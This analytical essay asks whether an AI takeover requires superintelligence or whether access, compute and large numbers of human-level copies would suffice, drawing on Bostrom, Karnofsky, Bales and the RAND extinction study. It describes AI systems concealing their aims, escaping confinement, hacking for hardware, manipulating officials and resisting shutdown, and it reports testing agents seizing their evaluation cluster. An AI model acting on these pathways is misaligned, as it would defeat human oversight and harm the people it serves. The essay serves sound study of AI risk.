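# Does a machine takeover require superintelligence, or are access to power and compute enough?

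## The singularity argument and its conditions for a machine takeover

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological growth passes beyond human control. On most accounts it results from an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves AI, so that capability rises faster and faster. Writers often link the singularity to a machine takeover, a lasting state in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens and people cannot stop them. But machines might conceivably take control without an intelligence explosion if they held enough of the things that control depends on. Knowing the steps of the original singularity argument helps in judging that possibility, because its proponents defended some steps at length and assumed others.

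### From an ultraintelligent machine to a singularity

The British mathematician Irving John Good stated the core of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this the intelligence explosion, and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

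Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. It does not predict a takeover, though Good allowed that the human race might become redundant. He valued the machine at a million times what the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth to the world, but was uncertain whether that value was positive or negative. B. V. Bowden had said on television that nobody should bother to build a machine as clever as a man, since there are easier ways of making human brains. Good replied that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary ability, they could probably get ultraintelligence for double the cost. He did not derive that figure, but it means his argument relied from the start on money and equipment in place of some of the cleverness.

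In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that Good had overlooked a disturbing consequence of the machine he described, which would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He expected it to cause a break in history, by analogy with the advantage people have over other animals. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster by simulating the world in their heads, and machines would run those simulations much faster again.

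Vinge then argued that people could neither confine such machines nor ban them. He compared confinement to being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He thought bans would fail because every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that outlawing it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. Vinge listed human extinction among the possible results.

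The house example is about speed alone. Vinge called a mind of human quality on faster hardware "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it amounted to much compared with the strong kind, since a dog's mind at very high speed would still be a dog's mind. Yet the mind that escapes in his example is the weak kind. The example ends with the escape, and Vinge did not explain how a machine would then come to govern anything.

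### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom filled much of that gap in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Brundage (2015), reviewing it in *Futures*, found it markedly clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and he distinguishes three forms of it.

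A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it would write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, by roughly the margin between people and elephants or chimpanzees.

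The collective form of superintelligence complicates the dispute because its members need not be smarter than people. Bostrom illustrates it with a planet that has Earth's present communications and a million times its population. If one Newton or Einstein arises for every ten billion people, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. A human-level system is an AI that can do roughly what a skilled person working remotely at a computer can do. Someone who claims that a vast number of these systems could seize the world may be describing a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, and so agreeing with him. But a 50% rise in world population would come nowhere near his threshold, so a wide range of machine workforces would be formidable and still fall short of his definition.

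He also thinks that adding more human-level systems may eventually stop helping. Some problems cannot be divided into pieces that separate workers can solve and check, and these might require a mind of higher quality. His tentative examples include "strategic cognition". If taking over the world is such a problem, more human-level systems would not solve it. He presents this as speculation and gives no test for identifying such problems.

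*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom uses three different conceptions of intelligence, including the ability to perform the cognitive tasks that people perform and a quantity measurable along a single dimension. The objection has some force here, because a system could match people at most tasks, or score far above them on some scale, and still be poor at acquiring control over anyone. Bostrom's argument for a takeover therefore also needs an account of particular skills, which he supplies.

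### From self-improvement to takeover

Bostrom's path begins when a machine roughly matches people in general reasoning. At first, its programmers do most of the work of improving it. At a later point, called the crossover, the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. After that, each gain in ability increases the effort that goes into the next. The speed of this process depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

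The speed of the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence affects whether one project can get far ahead of its rivals. If the transition takes hours or days, the leading project will probably finish before any other begins. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. In an intermediate case Bostrom describes, a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If it starts six months ahead of its nearest rival, it finishes three months before the rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom thinks such a gap could give the project a decisive strategic advantage, his term for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination.

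As evidence that leads of this length are realistic, Bostrom cites six military and space technologies of the twentieth century, in which the gap between the United States and the Soviet Union ran from about one month to about sixty. But a lead may not be enough for a takeover, since the United States had the fission bomb 49 months before the Soviet Union and did not come to rule the world. The outcome depends on what the leader can do while the lead lasts, and Bostrom's argument relies on how intelligent the leading machine has become by then.

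What it could do comes under the heading of "cognitive superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on them, gives six, with their uses:

- intelligence amplification, for raising its own intelligence;
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition;
- social manipulation, for escaping human control, winning support and steering what people do;
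- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and again for escaping control;
- technology research, for creating military force, surveillance or space transport;
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the takeover.

Bostrom measures these skills against the other agents around. Being good at hacking is not a superpower if the defenders are equally good.

In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the machine first depends on its programmers, then becomes better than them at designing AI and uses that skill to acquire the others. It hides its abilities and aims while it works out a plan and escapes any remaining confinement. It acts openly only once it is strong enough not to need secrecy. Bostrom imagines it attacking with technology it has invented. He says it could instead subvert politics, markets, the flow of information or existing weapons, though this would probably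 be slower.

The argument rests on a premise about people. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as the later book, Bostrom (2009) wrote that humanity owes its dominant position to the ingenuity of its brains rather than to strong muscles or sharp teeth. That seems right, but he also credits those brains with complex social organization and the accumulation of technical and economic advances, and that accumulation took a very long time. People had much the same brains tens of thousands of years ago and dominated far less. Human history is therefore decent evidence that intelligence can lead to control, but weaker evidence that it does so quickly or without accumulated resources.

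In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) keep the outline of the singularity argument. Their version goes from AI that matches the most competent people at most cognitive tasks, through a possibly rapid rise to superintelligence, to humanity's loss of control. They include the quality and manufacture of AI hardware in the feedback loop, and add that copying could make AIs far more numerous than people. They also report the sceptical reply that even the most brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production.

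### Two kinds of power, and two roles for compute

In discussions of takeover, "power" can mean either electricity or control over institutions, which is the ability to decide what companies, governments and armies do. Bostrom also uses "optimization power" to mean design effort. An AI system may use as much electricity as a city without deciding anything, while a finance minister can move an economy with the electricity of one office. The dependence runs mostly one way, because electricity reaches a data centre through contracts, permits and maintenance crews. Whoever controls the relevant institutions can usually cut it off, so a machine with plenty of electricity but no control over institutions has that electricity only as long as they allow it.

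One role of compute, meaning the chips and running time that AI systems need for training and operation, is as an input to self-improvement. Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady trend in hardware. Bostrom points out that once software reaches human level, more computers can run more copies of it, and faster computers can run them faster. He thinks enough hardware might already exist at that moment to run vast numbers of copies at great speed. He adds that a system that runs on one personal computer could grow a thousandfold for about a million dollars, but one that already needs a supercomputer would be far more expensive to enlarge. The leading systems of 2026 are of the second kind.

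Compute is also something machines would seize. Bostrom includes hacking in his list of superpowers partly because a machine could use it to steal hardware, and he mentions commandeering botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The argument looks circular unless one separates the compute that makes the machine intelligent from the compute it later seizes, because the machine needs intelligence to seize compute and compute to become intelligent. Bostrom answers that people willingly supply the early compute because the project looks promising, so in the original argument, too, people give the machine compute before it steals any.

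### The six conditions

Together, the three texts describe a takeover that depends on the machines' capability, aims and coordination; on compute, electricity and physical upkeep; on control over institutions; and on the failure of human resistance.

Good, Vinge and Bostrom all state the condition of capability and give it most of their attention. Good derives it from his definition, Vinge argues from the gap between people and animals, and Bostrom lists the advantages of digital minds, such as components that run about ten million times faster than neurons and the ability to copy a trained mind. They try to show that superintelligence would be enough for a takeover, but they hardly argue whether anything less would be. According to *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom even concedes that human intelligence would be enough for a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, if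 it had no opponents.

They also state that compute is needed, at least as an input. Good estimated that simulating a whole brain would cost a hundred billion dollars, or ten dollars a neuron, and doubted that anyone would provide more than a small fraction of that. He wrote that a machine could transform itself "by acquiring new equipment", but did not say from whom. Only Bostrom describes machines taking compute that belongs to others.

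The texts cover electricity and physical upkeep least. Good mentions electricity only in a parenthesis, noting that supercooled circuits would consume little of it. Vinge does not discuss who would repair the machines. Bostrom observes that new chip factories normally take several years to build, but he expects superintelligence to shorten the delay by revolutionizing manufacturing. His earlier essay *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* states the underlying assumption that the first superintelligence would probably develop any technology people can now foresee, and do so quickly. If so, it could handle its own upkeep, and the argument needs no separate account of it. An argument for takeover by systems of roughly human ability can't rely on that assumption, so it needs an account of how the power stations and factories would keep running.

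Good says nothing about control over institutions. Vinge presents governments as regulators who fail. He forecasts that automation will replace increasingly high-level jobs, but he treats this as a warning about unemployment and does not ask who will then make the decisions. Bostrom treats institutions mainly as obstacles. He expects governments to nationalize a project close to takeoff, or to destroy a rival's, and notes that the scientists who built the atomic bomb answered to the US military and, above it, to an elected government. The machine he describes gets around such institutions by manipulation or force. None of the three discusses at length the possibility that institutions might hand their decisions to machines in the ordinary course of business.

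Good raised the question of a machine's aims with the word "docile" but did not answer it. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able, so competition would favour machines without them. Bostrom gives the fullest argument that a machine's aims would be dangerous, which is that almost any final goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The Singularity Institute, a research organization, likewise saw the danger in competition for the scarce resources that humans need to survive, and dismissed resentful robots as science fiction. There is much less argument about whether machines would coordinate. Bostrom notes that a "copy clan", a group of identical programs with a common goal, would escape the quarrels of human organizations, and that an AI's own parts would be perfectly loyal to it. Coordination is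 nearly true by definition for a single superintelligence, but it is a substantial assumption for thousands of separate systems trained by competing companies and working on different tasks.

One condition for a takeover is that human resistance fails. Vinge and Bostrom argue for this openly, while Good allows that the machine might help people control it. Vinge argues that confinement and bans would not work, and Bostrom points to speed and secrecy. In a fast takeoff, people might not notice anything unusual until it was too late, and in a moderate one they would have no time to build new defences. Bostrom grants that a slow takeoff would offer "excellent opportunities" for political processes to adapt and respond. Without an intelligence explosion, the argument therefore loses his main reason for expecting resistance to fail and needs another.

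On the rival view, the superpowers matter as ways to get resources. Hacking gets hardware, economic productivity gets money, and social manipulation gets support. Superintelligence may then be just one way to get compute, electricity and control over institutions, and machines may not need it if their owners give them these things. A reader's comment under *Superintelligence 8* suggests that plenty of money and human-level persuasion could probably get human researchers to help with the work that the intelligence-amplification superpower was meant to do. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has argued more broadly that enough systems of roughly human ability could defeat humanity. But owners can often take back what they give, so at some stage the machines would have to keep these resources against their owners' wishes.

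## Fixing what counts as a takeover and how its conditions combine

The more machines set out to control, the more they would have to keep against their owners' wishes. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, might control one company's servers for a weekend. A population of agents might govern the world permanently. People call both outcomes takeovers, so someone who says access is enough and someone who says superintelligence is necessary can both be right about the outcome they have in mind.

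### Four outcomes, from one company's computers to the world

Loss of control comes in degrees, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) treats it that way in its advice to policymakers. Four outcomes are worth separating: the seizure of one company's computers, much of the internet, a government, and the world.

Something close to the seizure of a company's computers has already happened. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster running their evaluation, according to the host Rob Wiblin's introduction to a series of lectures by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Agents in that position need little beyond skill at breaking into systems, because somebody else provides the chips and electricity. The company's staff can end the seizure by switching the machines off, and the police, other firms and the government can still help them.

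Holding much of the internet would be harder to undo, since the machines would be running on computers with millions of owners in many countries. The machines would have to get past many different defences and get back in whenever somebody cleaned a computer. But they still wouldn't be governing anybody, and the owners could disconnect their hardware if they were willing to lose whatever they use the network for.

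That loss might be enough to stop them. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, describes an "ecosystem" of interdependent agents that nobody can shut down because human activities depend on it, as they do on the internet and the electricity grid today. He allows that these agents might be below human level, so human dependence could protect machines that are unable to protect themselves. An ecosystem like this isn't yet a takeover, because agents that can't be shut down don't necessarily decide what happens.

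A government consists largely of people who carry out orders, so hacking alone can't capture one. Machines would need officials and soldiers to obey them, or at least to approve whatever they propose. Capturing a government would give them tax revenue, armed force and a say in who gets electricity, which could be a step towards a larger takeover. Machines could also capture a government without any smaller takeover first, if officials came to rely on machines that had never broken into anything. Other governments would remain, with their own armies and AI systems.

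If machines took over the whole world, no outside government would be left to help. The machines would have to prevail over every state and coalition, and keep doing so. Takahashi defines Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage more strictly than Bostrom does, as having an effective countermeasure to every possible move by one's opponents. No human government has ever met that standard, and it is hard to see how anything short of superintelligence could. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a state with superintelligence could turn an international system without a ruler into a hierarchy, and that a superintelligence that escaped control might itself become the "hierarch".

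### What people would lose

Christiano sets a lower bar for what counts as a takeover. He defines it as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" as humans now do on Earth. If you, he or Donald Trump tried to stop them, the attempt would be as ineffective as a private citizen's attempt to stop the US military. He thinks there is a high risk of this within three years.

Humans are in charge today without a single leader or plan. By Christiano's definition, then, many AI systems in conflict with one another could have taken over, whereas Bostrom's singleton requires a single decision-maker. The comparison with the US military is ambiguous, because a private citizen can't stop an army but an organized country sometimes can. Christiano presumably includes Trump to say that even someone with a government behind him would fail. If so, the definition requires that organized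 resistance fail too, which is much more demanding than requiring only that individuals be helpless.

In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) asks what it means for AI to gain power and people to lose it, and which empirical claims have to hold for the first to lead to the second. He distinguishes "power-to", the capacity to do a broad range of things, from "power-over", the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. If someone has illegitimate power over you, you have lost something by definition. But a researcher who cures cancer and gets rich gains power-to, and so do the patients.

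The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, equipment and other resources help with almost any goal. Bales points out that this is a claim about power-to. It doesn't follow that people lose anything when machines gain such resources, and concluding that they do confuses two senses of power. Compute and electricity are power-to in his sense, so evidence that machines have a great deal of both is not by itself evidence that people have less control.

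He does think there are ways to fill the gap. Machines might take resources that people need, or use their resources to get power over people, either to make use of human labour or to stop humans from threatening them. He separates three kinds of human disempowerment that could result:

- Domination is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who runs the training with the team's consent has power over the players without dominating them.
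- Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build good day-to-day lives, with food, shelter and social connections.
- Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

These can occur separately. In one of Bales's examples, humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and lives well on them, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilization there. People in this example are not incapacitated, but they have no say in most of what happens. Disenfranchisement is the kind closest to a takeover, if it lasts. Among the writers concerned with this loss of influence, Bales cites Holden Karnofsky, who writes of AI "defeating" humanity. Such a defeat needn't involve a battle or any deaths.

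Some forms of domination would be fairly easy to reach. Bales thinks AI systems would plausibly be able to control people if they were capable and numerous enough, if people handed them crucial military and economic systems, and if they used these to gain wealth, technology and political power. They would have this ability even if they never used it. They could meet two of these conditions, numbers and access, without being cleverer than any human.

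The most radical kinds of disempowerment require what Bales calls extremely strong forms of AI empowerment, and he considers the case for expecting these speculative. They also depend on the systems' goals. A system that aims to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means, might seek control of all of civilization, while one that aims only to advise on a single share trade within the next minute would have little reason to. Bales calls the first sort of goal "broadly scoped" and treats whether AI systems will have such goals as an open empirical question. In a footnote, he grants that a coalition of systems might take control even for narrow goals if doing so were easy enough.

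Dominating people for their labour or for safety makes sense only for machines that are strong enough to gain power over people but weak enough to still need their labour or fear their anger. Bales calls this range a Goldilocks zone and is unsure that it exists. Systems of roughly human ability are the obvious candidates for it, since they would still need people to run the power stations. But they might often do better to pay people for that work and trade with them, because force invites retaliation and the humans who retaliated would have AI systems of their own.

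Bales ends with ten claims that bear on radical disempowerment. Three concern whether machines could get power if they sought it: goal-driven systems will be substantially more capable than people at a range of relevant tasks, they will outnumber people, and people will voluntarily hand them substantial power. He says radical disempowerment doesn't require all ten to be true and wouldn't be certain even if they were. He finds the case relatively strong if the assumptions of Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky hold, and notably weaker if they don't. That seems fair for the disenfranchisement of the whole species, but he doesn't discuss how much less would be enough to capture one government.

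### Why extinction and control have different conditions

RAND, a US research organization, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, summarized it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try.

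The team examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change. They concluded that even if AI launched all of the world's nuclear warheads, of which there are more than 12,000, some people would most likely survive, because humans are too numerous and too dispersed. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the farmland. Pathogens were a more plausible threat. One that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, when a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100%, but the AI would also have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.

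Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, since people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases are much more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave nowhere habitable. Somebody would have to organize their production without international monitors noticing.

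The team concluded from these cases that an AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without people once society had collapsed. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that an AI lacking any of the four would fail. Superintelligence isn't one of them, though an AI might need something like it to get them. Causing great harm would require less. The Sociable, a technology news site, reports from the study that AI could still cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to and gave it enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

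The Existential Risk Observatory, which works on risks of human extinction, objected that the study had overlooked control. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, observes that people who take power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's 9 million inhabitants. The reply adds that once an AI is in control, it can cause extinction at whatever pace it likes.

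The objection is right that control requires far fewer deaths than extinction, but the Dutch figure makes control look easier than it is. The bombers belonged to a state whose army was already in the country, and the figure leaves out what it took to build that army. The occupation also ended after five years because outside powers defeated the occupier. If a takeover must be a lasting state that people cannot stop, this seizure of one government fell well short of a takeover of the world.

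Controlling people is easier than exterminating them in some ways and harder in others. Machines that rule people can leave them at work in the power stations and chip factories, so as long as people obey, the machines don't need self-sufficiency, the ability to keep running and replace their hardware without human labour. An AI that meant to kill everyone would need to keep running at least until it had killed the survivors. But extinction has to succeed only once, while rulers have to keep defeating living opponents who may change their minds. A pathogen could also kill people whom no machine had ever governed. A commenter under the reply defends RAND's choice of a narrow question. The choice is defensible, but it means that the study's doubts about extinction offer little reassurance about takeover.

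### How access can replace capability

RAND's four requirements are necessary conditions, meaning the outcome cannot happen without them. A condition is sufficient if the outcome follows whenever it holds. Bostrom mostly argued that superintelligence would be sufficient for a takeover. The question here is whether superintelligence is necessary and whether access and compute are sufficient. The answer to both parts could easily be no.

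Conditions can also be substitutable, so more of one reduces the need for another. In Takahashi's example, a single agent could get a decisive strategic advantage by controlling most of the world's compute or by repeatedly improving its own physical infrastructure. He thinks compute is a poor substitute. An agent stays ahead of its rivals by predicting what they will do, and for many such problems the work grows so fast with the number of variables that the benefit of extra compute is only logarithmic, meaning that each doubling helps by the same amount. To avoid being outwitted, the agent would need orders of magnitude more compute than anyone else. Computers far apart also take time to coordinate, because no signal travels faster than light.

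He adds that the ability to predict matters more when the agents control similar amounts of matter and energy. By the same reasoning, capability should matter less for a side that already holds most of the resources. Machines need less capability to reach a given outcome when they have more access or face weaker resistance.

Suppose an AI agent tries to move a million dollars out of a company. Without a login, it has to break into the payments system or talk an employee into making the transfer, and then get past the fraud checks. With a login, it has to invent a supplier and a plausible invoice. If the company also lets it approve its own invoices and nobody reads the accounts, it only has to fill in a form. The skill required to take the same sum has dropped from an expert criminal's to a clerk's. But access lowers the skill required only while the agent has it, so if somebody reads the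 accounts and cancels the login, the agent needs the expert criminal's skill again.

Weak resistance also reduces the ability a system needs. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems not yet able to bring about a loss of human control. According to Axios, they would need to be much better at making long-range plans on their own, concealing what they do, slipping past oversight, getting into real-world systems and preventing people from switching them off. Only getting into real-world systems is a matter of access, but the skill the others require depends on how much people resist. Hiding is easy where nobody looks, and resisting shutdown takes little skill if the people in charge don't want to shut anything down. Testing a system in a well-guarded laboratory may therefore underestimate what it could do in a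 careless company, and testing it in a careless setting may overestimate what it could do against a state trying to stop it.

Access to one very dangerous system can replace a lot of capability if the aim is destruction. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. A machine with that authority could devastate continents even if it lacked the ability to govern a village. Ruling people requires many different decisions over a long time, so access would have to be much broader to replace as much capability.

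### Chains of premises and separate routes

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021, with later revisions), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith bases his argument on a chain of premises that must all be true. The "advanced capability" in his argument falls short of superintelligence, so the argument is directly relevant to less capable machines. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, likewise present the argument from power-seeking as holding only under certain assumptions.

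Dung gives a shorter argument of this kind in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. Dung reasons that it is practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100, and that somebody will build it because of incentives and coordination problems. Making such AI safe looks like a hard technical problem, so some of it will have the wrong goals. Disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of wrong goals, so this AI will try to do it. Dung concludes that if it is capable and tries, it will succeed.

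The word "capable" in this premise combines three of the disputed conditions. A system might be capable of disempowering humanity only in a world that had given it control of the armies. Nobody can put a sensible probability on this step of the chain without first saying how much access the system has and who is resisting it.

Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) takes the opposite approach and sets out many separate routes to catastrophe, any one of which would be enough. It also lowers the threshold from a decisive strategic advantage to a "major strategic advantage", which doesn't require the ability to dominate the world. These two changes are easy to confuse, since both make the outcome easier to reach. But adding routes makes a given outcome more likely, while lowering the threshold changes which outcome is being discussed.

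The two structures can occur in the same argument. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) outlines a chain in which AI systems have goals, the goals are bad, and the systems can take the future from humans. The last step holds if AI either destroys humanity rapidly or gradually comes to control the future by accumulating power and resources. Grace defines superhuman systems as only somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Yet in her outline the gradual route works because the machines have "far greater intelligence" than people, which is a stronger assumption. Anyone who argues that access is enough for the gradual route has to explain why machines that aren't much cleverer than their owners would gain those resources.

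### The arithmetic of combination

The same probabilities for individual conditions can make a takeover look fairly unlikely or very likely, depending on how the conditions are related. The singularity argument has six conditions (capability, compute, electricity and upkeep, control over institutions, shared aims, and the failure of resistance). If each has a probability of 0.8 and they are independent, the probability that all six hold is 0.8^6, or about 0.26. If either all of them hold or none do, it is 0.8.

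An estimate of the chance of a takeover should use the probability of each condition *given that the earlier ones hold*, because the conditions are correlated. A system that is very good at planning is probably also better at getting compute, winning over officials and defeating resistance. Sceptics tend to mistakenly multiply the probabilities as though the conditions were independent. If the first condition has a probability of 0.8 and each of the other five has a probability of 0.95 once the earlier ones are true, the probability that all six hold is 0.62.

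Correlation can also make a takeover less likely. For example, machines that visibly gain control over institutions may frighten people into resisting. The probability that six conditions at 0.8 all hold can therefore be lower than 0.26. It could even be zero, because each condition fails with probability 0.2, and six such failures add up to 1.2, which is enough to cover every possibility.

Assuming that correlated events are independent makes the estimated chance of a takeover too low when every step must succeed, but too high when any one of several routes is enough. For example, six independent routes with a probability of 0.1 each give a 0.47 chance that at least one succeeds. If all six succeed or fail together because they depend on the same thing, such as machines with hostile aims, the chance is 0.1.

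A condition also shouldn't be treated as necessary if something else can substitute for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that machines have a 0.3 chance of getting broad access to institutions. Their capability has a 0.5 chance of being enough for a takeover with that access, and a 0.05 chance without it. The total chance is 0.3 × 0.5 plus 0.7 × 0.05, or about 0.19. Treating broad access as necessary would give 0.15 and miss cases where a more capable system succeeds without that access.

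People who think a takeover is close are also prone to the error of counting a condition as met when only part of it is. Grace argues that economic pressure may push AI systems to pursue goals more consistently, but may not push them to a dangerous level of consistency, because both the strength of the pressure and that level are unknown. The same applies to access. AI systems already trade stocks and operate military drones, as Bales notes, but neither activity amounts to control of an economy or an army. Agents that use thousands of chips have some compute, but whether they have enough depends on what they would use it for, who could take it away, and how long they could keep it.

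## Whether many human-level systems could do the work of a superintelligence

Anyone with enough chips can run many copies of one AI system, so compute can increase the number of systems as well as their intelligence. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, bases his case for takeover without superintelligence on this. He recounts Bostrom's scenario of a machine with cognitive superpowers, but says the danger doesn't depend on it. He argues that systems with roughly human abilities could also defeat humanity if they came to outnumber people, had more resources and worked together.

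### Karnofsky's argument

By "defeat", Karnofsky means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He imagines a human-level system that arrives around 2036.

His argument starts from the fact that training a system takes far more compute than running it. The compute used to train the first human-level system could therefore run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That would be over a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google and over a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, but only 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

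The population then grows, because copies that do skilled work can earn money to buy hardware for more copies. They can also research how to run on less compute, so that the same chips can run more copies. Karnofsky thinks this could lead to billions of copies and a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. This feedback loop resembles the intelligence explosion, except that the number of workers can grow without any of them getting smarter.

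Finally, he argues that a population of AI systems with human-like skills, about as large as humanity and intent on disempowering it, would threaten civilization. He compares it to a planet of highly skilled people trying to bring down our civilization using only the internet. People could try to switch off the servers, but he expects that many systems to find hardware people can't reach, for example with help from human allies.

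Karnofsky deliberately leaves out why the systems would attack and asks the reader to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people consistently design AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity. This assumes both hostility and coordination, two of the hardest things to establish. He suggests that the systems could email one another, which explains how they would communicate but not why they would cooperate. When a reader asked him why, he replied that he saw no clear answer, though similar training might give the systems similar goals.

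The economic step is shaky. Karnofsky compares the copies to unusually well-paid people, such as scientists and quantitative traders, but those people earn so much partly because they are scarce. A hundred million new traders would mostly compete away one another's profits. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* makes a similar point about a single system. The system could start an online business as easily as anyone else, but it would struggle to earn more than average because other systems of similar ability would already be taking the same opportunities. Any money the copies earned would also go to their owners first.

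The argument's final step is that a serious threat could go on to defeat humanity. The Soviet Union was a serious threat, with nearly 300 million people and a huge nuclear arsenal, yet its rivals contained it for four decades. The copies would have advantages the Soviet Union lacked, because all of them would be skilled workers and none would need food or schooling. But they would start without territory or an army. The argument is much more convincing for billions of copies than for the several hundred million it starts with, so it depends heavily on their number growing that much.

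### How many copies the hardware could run

The starting number comes from a simple division:

copies = training FLOP / (FLOP per second per copy × 31.5 million seconds)

In a footnote, Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that each copy uses 10^14 FLOP per second. The compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the same compute could run roughly 300 million copies for a year.

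Karnofsky takes these inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the compute needed for transformative AI by comparison with the human brain. His figure for the compute needed to run one copy is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and his figure for training compute is about ten times what she expected to be available in 2036. Changing only the first figure to her central estimate would cut the number of copies to about 30 million. Karnofsky says using her central assumptions throughout would raise the number, but those assumptions also imply that human-level AI arrives later.

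The training runs of recent systems have been much smaller. The research organization Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5×10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in 2025, which is among the largest published estimates for a single model. If each copy takes as much compute to run as in Karnofsky's example, the formula gives about 160,000 copies, roughly two thousand times fewer than in that example. Copies that work day and night would each put in more than four times the hours of a full-time employee, so together they would equal about 700,000 staff. That is more people than many national armies have, but a tiny fraction of humanity. The formula estimates how many copies could run, but not whether the trained system is human-level.

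Later systems have probably used more compute. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. One more year of that growth would give 2×10^27 FLOP and about 630,000 copies.

The compute needed to run each copy is at least as uncertain. To produce one token (a piece of text usually shorter than a word), a language model performs about two operations for each active parameter, meaning each learned number it uses at that step. The compute needed per second is therefore about 2 × active parameters × tokens per second. A model with a trillion active parameters that produces 50 tokens a second needs 10^14 FLOP per second, which happens to match Karnofsky's assumption. Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so the sizes and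 speeds below are only illustrations.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Model size and speed | Cost per copy (FLOP per second) | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | Karnofsky's assumption | 10^14 | 320 million |
| 5×10^26 | 100 billion active parameters, 50 tokens a second | 10^13 | 1.6 million |
| 5×10^26 | 1 trillion active parameters, 50 tokens a second | 10^14 | 160,000 |
| 5×10^26 | 1 trillion active parameters, 500 tokens a second | 10^15 | 16,000 |
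| 2×10^27 | 1 trillion active parameters, 50 tokens a second | 10^14 | 630,000 |

The fourth row has a tenth as many copies as the third, but each works ten times as fast. The owner of a fixed amount of compute can run many slow copies, which would be something like Bostrom's collective superintelligence, or fewer fast ones, which would be something like his speed superintelligence.

The simple formula leaves out two factors that lower the count, perhaps severalfold. Working through long documents takes extra operations, and chips are usually less busy when generating text than in training because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Other factors raise the count. A training run that lasts three months uses only a quarter of what the same chips could do in a year, so the same hardware could run four times as many copies at once. A company may also own far more hardware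 than it uses for one training run.

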